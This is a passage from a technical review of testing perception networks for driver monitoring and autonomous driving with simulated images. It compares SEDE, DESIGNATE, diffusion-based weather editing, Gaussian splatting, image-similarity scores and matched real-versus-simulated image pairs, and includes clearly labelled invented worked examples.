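Selecting images by cluster may account for little of the improvement. In the 2020 experiments, retraining with HUDD raised the key-point network's accuracy from 45.0 to 75.2 per cent, but a baseline that did not select images by cluster reached 73.8 per cent. Across six networks, HUDD beat the better of two baselines by only 0.3 to 2.1 points, so most of the improvement came from retraining on additional images of any kind.

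SEDE renders new images directly from its rules, and the simulator supplies the labels. Fahmy and colleagues used 50 images per cluster, together with all the real training images and 5 per cent of the simulated ones. They limited the simulated images so that the network would not learn features real faces lack, such as unnaturally regular shapes. They then measured accuracy on real images:

| Network | Before retraining | After retraining with random images | With HUDD | With SEDE |
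|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, IEE-Faces | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head pose, IEE-Humans | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |
| Key-points, IEE-Faces | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |

The random images and HUDD's selection made two of the networks worse, while SEDE improved all three by 4.5 to 18.7 points, so the choice of images clearly mattered. However, these gains were measured on the same real test images that had supplied the failures. SEDE had built its training images to resemble those failures, so the test could no longer measure how well a network would do on other people. For the head-pose network trained with IEE-Humans, the gain of 18.7 points means it got about 93 more images right, all of a single person.

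Fahmy and colleagues also retrained each network three times and kept the version with the best result on those test images, which favours lucky results. If three networks are equally good and each gets about 60 per cent right on 500 images, the best score will be up to two points too high on average, and less if the networks tend to fail on the same images. This bias can't explain a gain of 18.7 points, but it matters more for one of 4.5. The other methods in the table had the same advantage, so it affects the size of the gains more than the ranking.

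Engineers can avoid both problems by dividing the real recordings before they start. With 40 recorded drivers, for example, they could use 20 to find failures and write rules, 10 to choose between retrained versions, and the last 10 for one final test. They must divide the recordings by driver, not by image. If the final result leads to more retraining, they need new drivers for the next final test.

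A network retrained on 50 simulated images from a failure region may have memorized them, so the tester needs new images from that region to check the fix. The tester also needs a new random sample from the whole range, because retraining can cause failures elsewhere. In the invented example, if retraining cut the failure rate inside the region from 38 to 8 per cent and changed nothing else, the overall rate would fall only from 4.75 to 3.25 per cent.

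## Making simulated images closer to real camera images

In the SEDE experiments, the networks' accuracy differed greatly between real and simulated images. Such a difference can come from the people and poses in each set or from how the images look. Testers can change the images to make them look more alike, but most ways of doing so give up some control over the scene or risk making the labels inaccurate.

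### Where simulated and real images differ

Some differences between simulated and real images come from the scene. A fast renderer only approximates how skin, wet asphalt and road paint scatter light, and light in a real cabin also bounces off the seats and windows. Real streets contain far more kinds of cars, signs and clothing than any library of 3D models. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, point out that AirSim, an open-source simulator from Microsoft, draws streets like those of American residential areas, which look very different from European towns. They also report, from their work with industry, that accurate simulators of car interiors are lacking.

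Other differences come from the camera. A real lens bends straight lines and darkens the corners of the image, and the sensor adds noise. If a pixel collects 10,000 electrons, the random variation is about 100 electrons (the square root), or 1 per cent. In a dark area, where a pixel collects only 100 electrons, the variation is about 10, or 10 per cent. A simulator without noise therefore makes the task too easy mainly in dark areas. Compression removes fine detail and can leave blocky edges. Real test images can also be misleading if engineers compress their recordings to save space but the network in the car receives uncompressed images.

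Lambertenghi and colleagues show four visible differences between a recorded street and a comparable simulation: the overall look of the image, the vehicle model, the road markings and the depiction of other road users. They do not determine whether any of these differences affects a test result.

### Modelling the camera

The most cautious remedy is to measure the real camera's distortion, blur, noise and compression and apply them to each rendered image. The tester keeps control of every parameter because the scene does not change.

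The labels also stay correct if the script moves them with the image. A simple model of lens distortion is r′ = r(1 + kr²), where r is a point's distance from the image centre divided by the focal length, r′ is the same ratio after distortion, and k sets the strength of the distortion. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 500 pixels from the centre has r = 0.5. If k is −0.1, r′ is 0.4875, so the point moves 12.5 pixels towards the centre. A script that distorts the image but not the label adds an error about three times the four-pixel limit that Fahmy and colleagues used for key-points.

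However, a camera model cannot correct flaws in the simulated scene, such as waxy skin or the small number of different faces. The model also needs to be checked over the whole range of brightness, as the earlier example of noise in bright eye images shows.

### Translating images with a generative network

To change the scene's appearance as well, testers use a network that makes the simulator's output look like a photograph. This is usually a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs.

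Pix2pix, a widely used GAN, trains on matched pairs, such as a photograph and its segmentation map, which labels each pixel with a class such as road, car or sky. CycleGAN does not need matched pairs. It trains one generator to make simulated images realistic and another to turn them back, and penalises any difference between the original image and the result of the round trip. This discourages the first generator from deleting a pedestrian, because the second would have to restore it. The first generator can still delete the pedestrian, however, because faint traces left in the pixels may be enough for the second to restore it.

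The tester's control over the translated image depends on the generator's input. A segmentation map records the outline of every object but not the lighting, so lowering the sun from 40 degrees to 5 changes neither the map nor the translated image. A cabin test with such a generator could not examine a turned head combined with side light. A generator that starts from the rendered image receives the lighting too, but it may still move or soften the shadows.

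After a neural network makes a simulated image more realistic, the test still uses the simulator's label, which assumes that every object has stayed in place. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) lists the known faults of these networks, which include missing objects, invented objects, wrong textures and colours that bleed into one another. If the network shifts a pedestrian, the label no longer matches the image, and a detector that correctly locates the pedestrian can fail the test. If the network deletes the pedestrian, the test records a miss even though the image no longer contains a pedestrian.

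Even rare deletions can distort a failure rate. Suppose a generator deletes 20 of 1,000 pedestrians and the detector misses 3 per cent of the remaining 980, or about 29. The test would count 49 misses, 41 per cent of them caused by the generator. A search for failures would make this worse, because the optimiser would select more scenes in which the generator deletes pedestrians.

Attaoui and colleagues used TACTIC, a tool that translates street photographs into other weather, and measured how well a network marked the cars by pixel-level intersection over union. The median was 80 to 90 per cent for sunshine, night and snow at night, but only 10 per cent for rain and daytime snow. When they inspected the rain and daytime snow images, they could see no cars. Without this check, a tester might have wrongly concluded that the network fails in the rain.

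### DESIGNATE

Attaoui and colleagues propose DESIGNATE, a method that places a GAN between the simulator and the tested network and searches for failures in the translated images. For each candidate test, AirSim places the car at a chosen position and angle and produces a segmentation map. Pix2pixHD, a high-resolution version of pix2pix, turns the map into a street image. The tested network then segments this image, and DESIGNATE compares the result with the original map.

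An evolutionary search based on NSGA-II tries to minimise both the network's accuracy and each image's similarity to those already found. It measures similarity by comparing features from a pre-trained network, as SAFE does, so two views of the same street count as similar even if all the pixels have shifted. An archive keeps images that differ enough from the rest, and replaces an image when the search finds a similar one on which the network does worse. Each run lasts 100 generations of 12 candidates.

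The search also discards unsuitable images. In the city tests, cars must fill more than 0 and less than 40 per cent of the image, and the camera car must be on the road. (The published formula reverses the first rule, but the text states it correctly.) A third rule, meant to catch translation faults, discards a translated image if the network's score for cars is more than 0.1 lower than on the untranslated version.

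Attaoui and colleagues tested two versions of DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel. One was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken mostly in Germany, and the other on photographs of Mars, for a project with the European Space Agency. The researchers built their own Mars simulator. The table gives the networks' scores on the images each method produced, for the car class in the city images and averaged over all classes in the Mars images. A lower score means that the method produced images that were harder for the network.

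| Test images | City, median | City, average | Mars, median | Mars, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE (search, translated) | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Search, untranslated | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Random, translated | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

In the city, DESIGNATE found harder images than the same search without translation. On Mars, the untranslated images were harder. Attaoui and colleagues attribute this to their crude simulator, whose unrealistic images caused failures that a real rover would not have. This is plausible, but it means that they count extra failures as a success in the city and as false alarms on Mars. They did not check individual failures in either setting against matching photographs.

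Some of the city failures are also doubtful. In at least a quarter of DESIGNATE's images, the network marked no car pixels correctly. Attaoui and colleagues noticed in a related experiment that distant cars disappear during translation. The third rule removes an image with a vanished car only if the network found that car in the untranslated image. If the network missed it there too, both scores are near zero and the image is kept. The rule can also remove genuine failures, because an image on which the network does well before translation and badly afterward may show the kind of missed failure that realistic images are meant to expose.

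The generator and the city network being tested were also trained on the same photographs. The generator may therefore produce cars much like those in the network's training data, which would make the test too easy. Training the generator on an independent set of photographs would avoid this.

Retraining gives indirect evidence about the images. Attaoui and colleagues added up to 900 generated images to each original training set, retrained the networks and scored them on 500 real photographs of streets and 966 of Mars, with higher scores being better. They repeated this ten times.

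| Images used for retraining | City, median | City, average | Mars, median | Mars, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Original training images only | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Random, translated | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Search, untranslated | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

DESIGNATE's images helped most in both settings. On Mars, the untranslated images lowered the average score slightly, which supports the view that they were misleading. The comparison is also fairer than the one for SEDE, because the failing images came from simulated scenes, not from the photographs used for the final measurement. But images can improve a network even if some of their labels are wrong, so the gain does not show how many of the failures were real.

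### Changing the weather with a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text description. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used three such methods to add new weather, seasons and landscapes to images from a simple driving simulator. Instruction editing changes the whole image according to a request such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting keeps the simulator's road pixels and redraws everything else. The third method adds a step after inpainting that blends the road with its redrawn surroundings, guided by the edges in the original image.

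A text description gives less control than a simulator parameter. The tester can ask for a dust storm but cannot set visibility to 50 metres, and so cannot sweep over visibility. The new conditions can also change the correct answer. Baresi and colleagues excluded snow-covered roads, where less grip might call for a different steering angle.

Baresi and colleagues checked the labels with a program that compares the road area in the original and new images and rejects the new one if the two differ too much. Depending on the method, 52 to 99 per cent of images were valid, and inpainting did best. People then judged 108 pairs of images and reached a clear verdict on 87. The program had accepted the new image in 51 of those 87 pairs, but people judged that three of the 51 showed a different road. The paper reports an error of 3 per cent because it divides by all 87. A tester who uses only the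 accepted images should divide by 51, which gives 6 per cent, with a Wilson interval of 2 to 16 per cent.

Diffusion models take seconds per image, which is too slow for a driving simulation, and consecutive images may not match. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained CycleGANs to imitate the diffusion models. Using the CycleGANs lengthened the simulations by only 2 per cent. In 108 simulated drives with four lane-keeping networks, they recorded 600 failures, 20 times as many as with the simulator's own weather and light settings.

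Instruction editing produced the least realistic images and caused the most failures. In the three conditions least like the training images (dust storm, forest and night), one network, DAVE-2, failed 74 times with instruction editing and 10 times with inpainting. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic images may have misled the networks, but the edited images were also further from the training data, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Without real drives in the same conditions, nobody can say how many of the 600 failures would occur only in simulation.

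### Rebuilding a recorded street

Neural rendering starts from recordings of a real place. In Gaussian splatting, a program represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs in three dimensions. It adjusts their position, size, colour and transparency until images rendered from the recorded camera positions match the photographs. It can then render the scene from nearby positions that the camera never occupied.

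In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) combine a splatting model with CARLA. They recorded a 450-metre residential street in Munich and rebuilt it in CARLA, using OpenStreetMap for the road and sensor data for the parked cars. CARLA calculates how the car moves, and the splatting model supplies the camera image. The tested network, a version of DAVE-2, steered the car at 20 km/h. It completed all three runs on the real street and all three with the splatting images. With CARLA's own images, it failed every time, after 20 to 23 per cent of the route.

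The more realistic images thus removed a failure that occurred only in simulation. The study could not test whether the simulation misses real failures, because the car never failed on the real street. Three runs are also very few. A system that fails 60 per cent of the time would still complete three in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The simulated car finished the route, but 67.3 per cent of its recorded positions were outside the driving corridor, by half a metre on average. The real car never left the corridor.

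This realism leaves testers with less control over the scene. The recording fixes the light and the weather, and the camera has to stay close to the recorded route. Jannussi and colleagues reconstruct only static scenes so far, so a tester cannot yet make a pedestrian step out between the parked cars. Moving a parked car in CARLA would change its label but not its position in the image.

Even without such changes, labels and images can disagree, because they come from two separate copies of the street. When Jannussi and colleagues compared CARLA's segmentation maps with those of the real street, the overlap was 0.85 for the road but only 0.58 for cars. A network that marked every car in the photographs perfectly would score about 0.58 against CARLA's labels. This mismatch matters more for a detector than for a steering network, which is tested by the outcome of the drive.

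### What image-similarity scores measure

Researchers often judge these methods by how closely the new images resemble real ones. The most common scores are:

| Score | What it compares | Better |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | The squared differences between matching pixels, on a logarithmic scale | Higher |
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and structure of two matching images | Higher |
| LPIPS | Features that a pre-trained network extracts from two matching images | Lower |
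| FID | The average and spread of such features in two whole sets of images | Lower |
| KID | The features of two whole sets, without assuming a normal distribution | Lower |

In the Munich experiment, splatting raised PSNR from 11.23 to 16.72 decibels, which means the typical pixel error fell from about 70 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 255. Jannussi and colleagues report the PSNR gain as 48.8 per cent, but a percentage change means little on a logarithmic scale. FID fell from 245.9 to 37.7.

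FID is calculated as |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features in each set. FID does not depend on which image belongs to which label. Shuffling the translated images so that each had another image's label would leave FID unchanged but make the test worthless. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare matching images, but a missing pedestrian 12 pixels wide hardly affects an average over a million pixels.

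Lambertenghi and Stocco measured how well 13 scores predict a network's errors on translated images. They used a vehicle detector on 1,064 pairs of real and simulated street images, and a steering network on 197 pairs from a model car on an indoor track. For the detector, a higher PSNR correlated with larger errors on images from pix2pix, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35. For the steering network, a higher PSNR correlated with smaller errors, as one would hope, but only weakly for pix2pix. A score that helps predict errors on one task can therefore be misleading on another.

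A score that compared only the outlines of the relevant objects (vehicles for the detector and the road for the steering network) did better. Its correlation with the errors was 0.15 to 0.57 for the detector and 0.31 to 0.44 for the steering network, always with the expected sign. Baresi and colleagues used this score in their label check. The score is useful for finding damaged labels, but even a correlation of 0.57 explains only about a third of the variation in the errors.

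### Comparing the evidence behind an output

Simulated images need to be realistic only so that test results apply to real camera images. A tester could therefore skip the similarity scores and compare the network's outputs on matched real and simulated images. However, the outputs can agree even when the network relies on different features in each image. For example, a steering network might use the lane markings in the photograph and the edge of the sky in the simulated image, and give the same angle by chance.

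Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, try to detect this. For each image, they calculate a decisive map, which shows where small changes would alter the output. An optimiser adjusts the pixels to minimise

(s(x′) − t)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered image and s is the network's output as a single number, such as the steering value. The target t is 0.1 away from the original output. The second term keeps the changes small, and the third keeps the altered image smooth. After 60 or 80 steps, the program selects the smallest change that achieved at least 80 per cent of the shift. The decisive map shows the size of this change at each pixel, averaged over the colour channels.

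The program reduces each map to a grid of 16 by 16 cells and takes the mean squared difference between the real and synthetic maps. For example, if the grid had only four cells, with values 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0 in the real map and 0.01, 0.04, 0, 0 in the synthetic map, the distance would be (0.0009 + 0.0009)/4, or 0.00045. The distance is above zero, although both maps have the same total, because the most influential area has moved. A second measure averages the map over each type of object, such as road, pole or sky, to show which types gained or lost influence.

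Safaei and colleagues applied this method to 96 photographs from the KITTI collection and matching synthetic images from ten diffusion-based generators. They tested three networks with fixed weights, which estimated a steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. Of the 2,880 cases, 426 (14.8 per cent) ranked high both for similarity of image and output and for difference in evidence. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 389 cases (13.5 per cent) would do so by chance. The 426 cases are therefore useful as a list of images to inspect, but they do not show how often a network is right for the wrong reason.

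If similar outputs came from similar evidence, the rank correlation between output agreement and distance would be strongly negative. On the 96 pairs, it was 0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. On 60 pairs from two scenes that the generators had not been trained on, it was between −0.07 and −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A poor measure of evidence would also give correlations near zero, so Safaei and colleagues tested the map. They trained one copy of the steering network to rely on a small patch in the corner of the image, and another to keep using the road. The two copies' outputs matched the original network's equally well. The first copy's map was concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the chance level, and it was about twice as far from the original's map as the second copy's map was. At least for steering, the map can therefore detect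 a change in the evidence a network uses that its outputs do not reveal. A similar test did not work for the other two networks.

Distances based on a second way of calculating the maps had a rank correlation with the original distances of 0.87 for the drivable area, but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. For steering and lane lines, then, the distance depends heavily on the method. The drivable-area result is the most convincing, because the two methods give similar rankings there and the link with output agreement is still weak.

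The study has other limits. The 96 pairs come from three scenes, and the two extra scenes belong to the same collection. The generators were trained to imitate Virtual KITTI, a computer-made copy of the KITTI streets, so "similar in image" means close to that copy, not to the photograph. Three of the ten generators produced visibly broken images, but leaving them out did not change the overall finding. Output agreement was low throughout, averaging 0.12 for lane lines on a scale up to 1. One lane-line example that Safaei and colleagues present as faithful scored 0.20, which is high only compared with the rest.

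They also trained six of the generators to reduce the difference in evidence. None reduced it significantly more than the generator without such training. This contradicts an earlier result from the same group, which used a lighter form of adjustment and a different test. With only 96 pairs, the comparison could also have missed a small benefit. For now, the map is better suited to checking images than to producing them.

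The check takes only about one second per image, so a tester could run it on pairs with matching outputs and look first at those with the largest distances. Safaei and colleagues caution that a small distance is no evidence of safety. It also does not show that the network fails on the same images in the real and simulated sets. The tester can find that out only by counting failures on matched pairs of real and simulated images.

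## Checking simulated failures against real images

A simulated failure counts as real only if the network also fails in the matching real situation. To check this, the tester finds or creates that situation, photographs it, and runs the network on the photograph and the simulated image with the same weights and failure criterion. Fahmy and colleagues did not match their real and simulated images in this way, so they could not tell from the difference in accuracy between the two sets which simulated failures were real.

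### What a thousand matched pairs show

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 situations at random from the tested conditions and obtains a real and a simulated image of each. The results are invented:

| | The network fails on the real image | The network is right on the real image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It fails on the simulated image** | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| **It is right on the simulated image** | 20 | 942 | 962 |
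| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two results agree in 972 pairs, or 97.2 per cent. This figure is not very informative when failures are rare. If the simulated images were so easy that the network never failed on them, the results would still agree in 95 per cent of pairs, but the simulation would predict none of the real failures.

Of the 38 simulated failures, 30 (79 per cent) are real. Engineers can use this figure to decide whether to act on a simulated failure straight away or check it first. If they acted on all 38 without checking, about one investigation in five would be wasted.

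The simulation predicted only 30 of the 50 real failures (60 per cent). This figure matters most when deciding whether to trust a pass in the simulator, because the other 20 cases passed in simulation but failed on real images. Even with 1,000 pairs, the estimate is imprecise because it is based on only the 50 real failures, and its Wilson interval runs from 46 to 72 per cent.

The table also suggests that the simulation is too easy, with 20 missed failures and only 8 simulated-only ones. If both kinds were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. A later section explains how to correct a simulated failure rate with real data.

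All of this depends on drawing the situations at random. A tester who recreates only the 38 simulated failures can fill in the top row and calculate the 79 per cent, but learns nothing about real failures that the simulator missed.

Some disagreements between simulated and real results come from the failure limit or the labels, not the simulator. If the limit is 5 degrees, errors of 4.9 degrees in simulation and 5.1 in reality count as a missed failure, so it helps to compare the errors themselves too. The label on the real image may also be wrong, for instance because the driver glanced away from the target.

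### Rebuilding the scene with real objects

In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) recreated simulated scenes by hand. They first placed 3D models of everyday objects, such as a mug, a hammer and a sandal, in a virtual copy of a studio room that reproduced its shape, materials and lighting. They tested ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, on renderings of these scenes. For each object, they selected five renderings that the classifier got wrong and five that it got right. They then put the real object in the same position in the real room and photographed it with a phone, using an app that laid a translucent copy of the rendering over the camera view to help them line up the shot.

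The classifier was right on both the simulated and real images or wrong on both in 85 per cent of cases. Results tended to match better for the bowl, mug and sandal than for metallic objects such as the hammer and drill. The 3D scans could not capture how shiny a surface was and tended to record reflections as part of its colour, although Leclerc and colleagues adjusted the textures by hand. A cabin simulator may have similar trouble with a driver's glasses.

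The 85 per cent cannot be compared with the 97.2 per cent in the invented example, because half of these renderings were failures by design. It also does not show what share of real failures the simulation would predict. Suppose that 85 per cent of simulated failures are real failures and 85 per cent of simulated passes are real passes. If the network fails on 40 of 1,000 random simulated images, 34 of those failures are real. But the network also fails in reality on 15 per cent of the other 960, or 144, so the simulation predicts only 34 of 178 real failures (19 per cent). If the network instead fails on 500 of the simulated images, the simulation predicts 85 per cent of real failures.

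Another result from the same paper shows why the images need to match. On a plain white background, the classifier recognised 17.5 per cent of the renderings of a bowl, compared with 84 per cent of the bowl photographs in ImageNet. That particular bowl may be hard to recognise, since it was one of the objects whose matched results were more reliable. A tester with only the unmatched figures might blame the simulator instead.

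The experiment covered one classifier and one carefully copied room. Leclerc and colleagues also studied how 408 downloaded backgrounds affected recognition of a coffee mug, but did not recreate those scenes. With five failures per object, one photograph changes an object's result by 20 percentage points, so the rates for individual objects are rough.

A driver's pose is harder to recreate than the position of a mug, because people cannot hold their heads at exactly 63 degrees on request. It is easier to photograph the driver first, measure the head angle and the position of the light, and then render an image with those values.

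### Searching recordings for the same situation

A large collection of real recordings may already contain a situation that caused a failure in simulation. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes describing the failure scenario as a short program and searching the labels of a real dataset for matches. The tester can then run the network on the matching images.

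A tester can describe a traffic scene in Scenic, a programming language that accepts ranges instead of exact values. For example, a program might ask for a car 4 to 10 metres ahead of the camera car and outside any intersection. A recorded scene matches if the program could have produced it, so a car 7 metres ahead and outside any intersection matches, but one 12 metres ahead does not. The search for a match checks one part of the scene at a time, beginning with the camera car's position and heading, and fixes each recorded value before moving on, which keeps the equations small. A matching scene may contain extra road users. The search may have to try every way of assigning recorded cars to the cars in the program, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of cars.

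Kim and colleagues evaluated the search by comparing it with three people on 700 nuScenes images, each with at most four objects. In the table, an image counts as selected by the people only if all three selected it.

| Scenario | Images selected by people | Images found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing an intersection | 5 | 7 |
| Camera car driving against the traffic | 0 | 2 |
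| Two vehicles in each direction | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The search found all 49 images that the people had selected and 20 more. Twelve of the extra images were correct matches that the people had missed. The other eight were wrong because the labels placed a pedestrian in the intersection who was actually on the pavement beside it. The search saves labour but not necessarily time, since it took 7 to 40 minutes per scenario, and so at least 68 minutes for all five, while a person needed about an hour.

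The paper shows that the search can find matching images, but not that simulated failures also occur on real images. Kim and colleagues chose the five traffic scenarios instead of taking them from failures in a simulator, and they did not run a perception network on the matches. A tester who did so would need enough matches to make it unlikely that the network got them all right by chance. If the network fails on 40 per cent of images in a failure region, it will get two matching images right 36 per cent of the time, but all of ten less than 1 per cent of the time.

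The search can use only what the labels contain. In this experiment, they gave each object's position, heading and type, so the search could not select images with low sun or a wet road. To apply a rule about yaw and lighting angle, someone would first have to measure both in the real cabin recordings. If the search finds no matches, the manufacturer knows which situations to record next.

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to video, so that a program can describe behaviour such as a lane change. The search judged 16 of 20 clips correctly. The mistakes came from errors in labels that another network had predicted, such as a left turn that became a right turn halfway through. With eight road users there are up to 40,320 possible assignments, and the search exceeded its ten-second limit. This experiment, too, tested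 only the search.

### Datasets with a simulated copy

A paired dataset reproduces real recordings in a simulator. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) explains that these datasets differ in how much they reproduce. nuCarla copies only the sensor layout and data format of nuScenes. DIVA-Sim rebuilds the roads in nuScenes clips and replays the recorded movements of road users, and Virtual KITTI also reproduces buildings and trees. In Virtual KITTI 2, the camera follows the recorded path frame by frame. Safaei and colleagues used this dataset to compare the evidence behind outputs.

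*C-DFF* (2026), a related method for comparing that evidence, requires well-aligned image pairs because misalignment makes the measured difference too large. Misalignment also exaggerates differences in failures. If the simulated camera is half a metre too far to the left, a parked van may hide a pedestrian in only one of the two images.

For *DrivIng*, Rößle, Xie and colleagues (2026) recorded an 18-kilometre route by day, at dusk and at night, with six cameras and a laser scanner. They rebuilt it in CARLA with more than 1,200 buildings and 10,000 traffic signs. For each of the roughly 63,000 labelled frames, a script clears the simulated scene and puts every road user back in its recorded position. The script uses a model of the same type and the closest available size, so size and appearance may differ from the recording. The label for the simulated image should therefore use the size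 of the replacement model. The faces and number plates in the real images are also blurred for privacy, a difference the simulator did not cause.

The published benchmarks for this dataset use only the real recordings, so they do not show how often a detector fails on both images of a pair. That comparison should count road users as well as frames, because the cameras' labelled frames are a tenth of a second apart and neighbouring ones are nearly identical. The dataset contains 758 tracked pedestrians but only six animals, too few to estimate how often a detector misses them.

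A paired dataset can only confirm results for the conditions in the recording. The night drive averages 12.8 objects per frame and the day drive 20.6, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of darkness. In CARLA, the tester can replay the daytime traffic at night, but the result then has no real image to be compared with.

Testers can also use pairs to improve the simulated images. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) describes adjusting an image generator to reduce differences in how networks respond to real and synthetic images. This raised the correlation between safety-critical errors on the two. The final check then needs pairs that weren't used for the adjustment.

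### Synthetic faces as a benchmark

In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) compared whole datasets instead of matched images. The University of Luxembourg team tested 24 face recognition networks, which decide whether two images show the same person, on 12 synthetic and seven real datasets. They first checked whether the networks ranked in the same order on the synthetic datasets as on the real ones.

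They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of networks and d is the difference between a network's two ranks. The result is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. With four networks, a synthetic dataset that swaps only the best two scores 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

The best datasets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, both had an average correlation of 0.87 with the real benchmarks over four error measures. Two datasets designed specifically for benchmarking did worst, with 0.03 for SynMulti-PIE and −0.52 for ControlFace10k. Even the best two reproduced the actual scores less well, as the average differences in percentage points show:

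| Measure | MorphFace | Vec2Face |
|---|---|---|
| Share of image pairs judged correctly | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Error rate when false matches and false rejections are equally common | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| False rejections when 1 in 100 pairs of different people match | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| False rejections when 1 in 1,000 such pairs match | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| False rejections when no such pair matches | 23.8 | 23.8 |

A buyer could therefore use these datasets to choose between networks, but not to show that one meets an error limit. The 24 networks in the study varied widely in quality, so the datasets may be unreliable for choosing between very similar networks, as two versions of one product often are. The differences are largest at the strictest setting, where results depend on a few unusually similar pairs of strangers. Failure testing also depends on rare images, so good agreement on ordinary faces would not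 be enough.

Realistic images also did not guarantee a high rank correlation. CemiFace was closer to the real photographs than MorphFace by FID, but its average rank correlation was only 0.65. Biometric Update's *Synthetic face datasets show potential for biometrics benchmarking*, a news report on the study, adds that synthetic datasets would not replace tests with the intended users, cameras and demographic groups.

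Driver monitoring and face recognition both have to cope with turned heads, poor light and partly covered faces. But a recognition network should tell people apart regardless of where they are looking. A gaze network has to estimate gaze direction, whoever the driver is, and millimetre differences around the eye matter for that task. The study's synthetic people have no real counterparts, so it cannot show whether a network that fails on a simulated image would also fail on a matching real one. Its results are encouraging for comparing driver-monitoring networks, but they are weak evidence about whether any particular simulated failure would occur with real images.

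One of the study's methods does apply to matched pairs. Borsukiewicz and colleagues also measured how much the real benchmarks disagree with each other, and argue that a synthetic benchmark should not disagree with them more than they disagree among themselves. To make a similar comparison, the tester can take a second real photograph of each situation. If the network passes on one real photograph and fails on the other in 15 of 1,000 situations, about half of the 28 disagreements in the first table could occur even with a perfect simulator.

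### Which real images to collect for driver monitoring

A brief search of gaze research found no study from 2025 or 2026 that ran one fixed network on matched real and simulated images of drivers. Such a study may still exist in gaze research or in drowsiness detection, which the search did not cover in depth. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* notes that researchers have not sufficiently explored how reliable gaze estimation is in real driving.

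The closest studies concern eye-tracking glasses. *Digitally Prototype Your Eye Tracker* trained separate networks on real and synthetic images and found that changes to the camera had similar relative effects on both, but each network did poorly on the other kind of image. *EyeDiT* (2026) trained a network on generated eye images and reports a typical gaze error of about 3.5 degrees on real images of new people. This result shows that the generated images are useful for training, but not that a failure on one of them would also occur in reality.

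A manufacturer therefore has to collect its own evidence. The real images should cover the conditions that the simulator handles badly or leaves out:

| Condition | What to record |
|---|---|
| Glasses | The same driver without glasses, with clear lenses and with sunglasses |
| Infrared light | Images from the product's own camera and lamps, by day and at night |
| Skin tone | Several drivers in each group, in the same positions and light |
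| Age | Young and old drivers, including some with drooping eyelids |
| Occlusion | Masks, hats, hair, hands, and heads turned so that one eye is hidden |

*SGAP-Gaze* (2026), which describes recordings from an instrumented car, lists glare, poor light and reflections from sunglasses among the difficulties of real driving that simulated driving environments usually lack or represent poorly. This probably refers to people filmed in driving simulators, so even images of real faces are not enough if the tester records them only in a laboratory.

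Five skin-tone groups and two age groups make ten combinations. With five drivers in each, the tester needs 50 drivers, and each can wear all the types of glasses. If a problem affects one driver in 20, there is a 92 per cent chance that it affects at least one of the 50, but only a 23 per cent chance that it affects at least one driver in a given group of five. The tester should therefore not conclude from success with five drivers that the network works for everyone in their group.

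The real images should come from both inside and outside the failure regions that the simulator predicted. Images from inside show whether those regions are real, but a failure region that the simulation missed completely can be found only with images from outside.

Suppose the predicted region covers 5 per cent of the tested conditions, as in the earlier example. Each of the 50 drivers provides four random situations from inside it and 16 from outside. The tester then renders a matching image for each and runs the network on both. The results are invented:

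| | Real images | Real failures | Also failed in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the predicted region | 200 | 60 | 45 |
| Outside it | 800 | 32 | 12 |

If the tester had collected images only inside the region, the simulation would seem to predict 75 per cent of real failures (45 of 60). Adding both rows gives 57 of 92, or 62 per cent. This is still too high, because 20 per cent of the images came from the region, which covers only 5 per cent of the conditions.

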